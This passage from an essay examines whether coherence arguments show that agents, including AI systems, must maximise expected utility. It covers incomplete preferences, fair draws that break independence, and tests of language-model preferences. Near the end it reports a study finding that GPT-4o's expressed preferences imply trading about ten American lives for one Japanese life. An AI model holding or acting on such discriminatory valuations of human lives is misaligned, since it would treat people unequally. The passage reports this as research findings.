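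1. Ann has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because it is worse than X, but she prefers Y to Z.
2. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X.
3. Everything she could still get was therefore worse than X. She could have foreseen this, so she would not have turned down X in the first place.

Someone with incomplete preferences can therefore avoid dominated strategies, even though no expected utility function represents her preferences. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they do not apply to her. Altruists are especially likely to have incomplete preferences, because it is often hard to say which person's claim is stronger.

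### What the theorems and money pumps do together

The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that every theorem starts from some conditions, so the need for complete preferences does not rule out coherence theorems. His own small theorem assumes that an agent has a price for every switch from one possible world to another, and that no series of switches that ends where it began costs the agent money overall. If the agent would pay to move from world 1 to world 2, and from world 2 to world 3, then it must demand money to move from world 3 back to world 1, because otherwise the three switches would form a money pump.

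Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it only rules out cycles, which is much less than the coherence argument needs. Both agreed that it also assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every switch. By the end, they disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious error. They agreed that if an agent's preferences are complete and transitive, the complete class theorem can supply the rest of the argument. Shah also thinks that coherence theorems can't by themselves establish that AI is dangerous, because someone must first argue that AI systems will have goals. He considers it plausible for other reasons that they will.

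Another defence is that expected utility remains the best available model of a rational agent, even if its foundations have gaps, just as Newton's theory of gravity remains useful. Critics answer that we know when Newton's theory fails and by how much. People and animals often depart from expected utility, and we have no simple rule for predicting when they will.

Shah's reply deals with agents who can't rank their options, but the mother's preferences are complete and transitive. Whether the complete class theorem applies to her depends on what counts as domination. The theorem compares policies one circumstance at a time. By that standard, giving Abby the whole treat dominates tossing a coin for a treat with a bite missing. But in the coherence argument, a strategy is dominated only if it is better in no respect the agent cares about, and the coin toss is fairer.

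Comparing options circumstance by circumstance assumes that the value of what happens on heads does not depend on what would have happened on tails. Someone who cares about equal chances rejects that assumption. The complete class theorem relies on it, so the theorem can't show that she is making a mistake.

### Which altruists are counterexamples

Robert wants nothing for himself, and his choices still fit a utility function, so unselfishness alone doesn't make an agent a counterexample. An altruist with cyclic preferences supports the coherence argument. When Ann follows the majority and approves three changes that leave each stranger $3 poorer, she defeats her own purpose. If she were better at helping people, she would notice this and weigh their interests differently.

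A fair-minded altruist who breaks independence as a matter of policy is a better candidate. Suppose Robert has one liver to give, and two children, Johnny and Lucy, need it equally. He doesn't mind which of them he saves, but he would pay $1,000 to hold a fair draw rather than choose. He holds the draw once and gives the liver to the winner. If an outcome consists only of who survives and how much money is left, he violates independence. But a trader can't sell him a second draw, because both children have already had their chance.

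The draw costs Robert $1,000, which is one five-hundredth of the $500,000 it usually takes him to save a life. But he gets something he cares about in return, so the draw is not a dominated strategy in the sense the coherence argument requires.

Yudkowsky considers a similar defence for people who break independence because they like certainty. He grants that someone may value the feeling of being certain, and that this doesn't fit the expected utility formalism. But he doubts that a minute of comfort is worth much when millions of dollars or people's lives are at stake. The objection is weaker against Robert, because the draw is for the children's benefit rather than his own peace of mind, but it gets stronger as the price of the draw rises. If a fair draw cost $5 million, Robert would be giving up about ten other lives for it, and the people he failed to save could reasonably complain.

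Gustafsson would object that keeping to a plan is irrational unless fairness is part of the outcome. That objection matters less for predicting how capable agents will behave than for a theory of rationality, because the prediction depends on which agents avoid losses. An agent that is losing money to a trader can stop the loss by changing its preferences to satisfy independence or by keeping to its plans. Both work, so the advantage of avoiding losses gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. An agent that foresees the loss even has a reason to become one that keeps to its plans.

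The first premise is therefore doubtful even for agents with complete and transitive preferences. The doubt doesn't extend to everyone who breaks independence. Fairness itself gives Robert a reason to stop after one draw. The participants who kept redividing their lottery tickets had no such reason, and an agent without one would need some other motive to keep to its plans.

### When fairness is part of the outcome

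Like Broome, Fallenstein thinks that how a choice was made can be part of the outcome, and adds a new argument for this. Suppose a parent has one old car to give to one of two children. The parent could toss a coin, or ask the children's eccentric kindergarten teacher which of them was better behaved. If the parent thinks the teacher is equally likely to name either child, both methods give each child the same chance. A parent who would use the coin but not the teacher cares about something besides the probabilities. If the method is not part of the outcome, this parent has already rejected the VNM framework before the independence axiom is considered.

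Fallenstein also says that an outcome should describe the world without reference to who is acting, because two AI systems with the same preferences could come into conflict if each cared about which of them was in control. Under this limit, the mother can aim for a world in which parents treat their children fairly, but not specifically for her own fairness to her children. She might then have to cheat Sam if doing so somehow led two other parents to be fair. Many people would refuse, because they think of fairness as a duty that governs their own conduct. Dropping the limit would allow for this but would also remove one of the few restrictions on what can count as an outcome.

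Without restrictions, the conclusion of the coherence argument becomes trivial. Shah pointed out in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function if outcomes are complete histories of the world. One such function assigns 1 to every history in which the agent does what it would do anyway, and 0 to every other history. A robot that only twitches therefore maximises expected utility. So does someone who keeps paying for trades that return her to where she started, since her utility function can assign 1 to histories in which she makes exactly those trades.

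Fallenstein's readers ran into the same problem. One asked why the title was not "Why you already maximize expected utility". Another answered that people often change their choice when someone describes the same gamble in terms of gains instead of losses, which no utility function over the results allows. This example refutes the first reader's claim unless the wording can be part of the outcome.

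For the mother, the coherence argument has different implications depending on how much goes into the outcome.

| What an outcome includes | Do the mother's preferences fit expected utility? | What expected utility predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the treat, and how much of it | No | She won't give up a bite for a coin toss |
| The same, and whether the draw was fair | Yes | She will give up some of the treat for a toss, up to a limit |
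| The complete history of the world | Yes, as anyone's would | Nothing |

The middle row is not trivial, but it depends on information that the axioms don't provide. The same is true of predictions about power and resources. Like any other agent with a use for money, a fair-minded Robert still wants a bigger budget, because he could then buy more livers and hold fewer draws. But he might refuse to take a liver from another hospital, even if he could save an extra child with it, because that would be unfair to the other hospital's patients. To predict whether he would refuse, we would have to know what he considers fair, not just that he maximises some utility function. The same goes for an AI system.

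### Tests on language models

Researchers have begun to test whether the preferences that AI systems express fit the axioms. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. For the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. The larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its possible results. Some choices concerned other people's lives, and GPT-4o's implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Preferences can therefore be about other people, nearly transitive and morally objectionable at once. But the researchers did not test independence separately, and a list of outcomes can't reveal a concern for fair chances if it leaves out how people's chances compared.

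It is also unclear how much these preferences affect what the models do. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found similarly consistent rankings in seven newer models, mostly for outcomes in which people or animals survive. They then asked the models for essays, translations and other writing, promising that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. A panel of language models preferred work done for a highly ranked outcome to work done for a low-ranked one only 51 per cent of the time, which could be due to chance. When the prompt simply urged the model to do its best, the figure was 77 per cent. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models how much a described user would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels. The models' prices for single items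 often conflicted with their direct comparisons of two items, so no single utility function in dollars fitted both. However, the models were estimating someone else's preferences, and a ranking can be transitive even when the prices attached to it are inconsistent.
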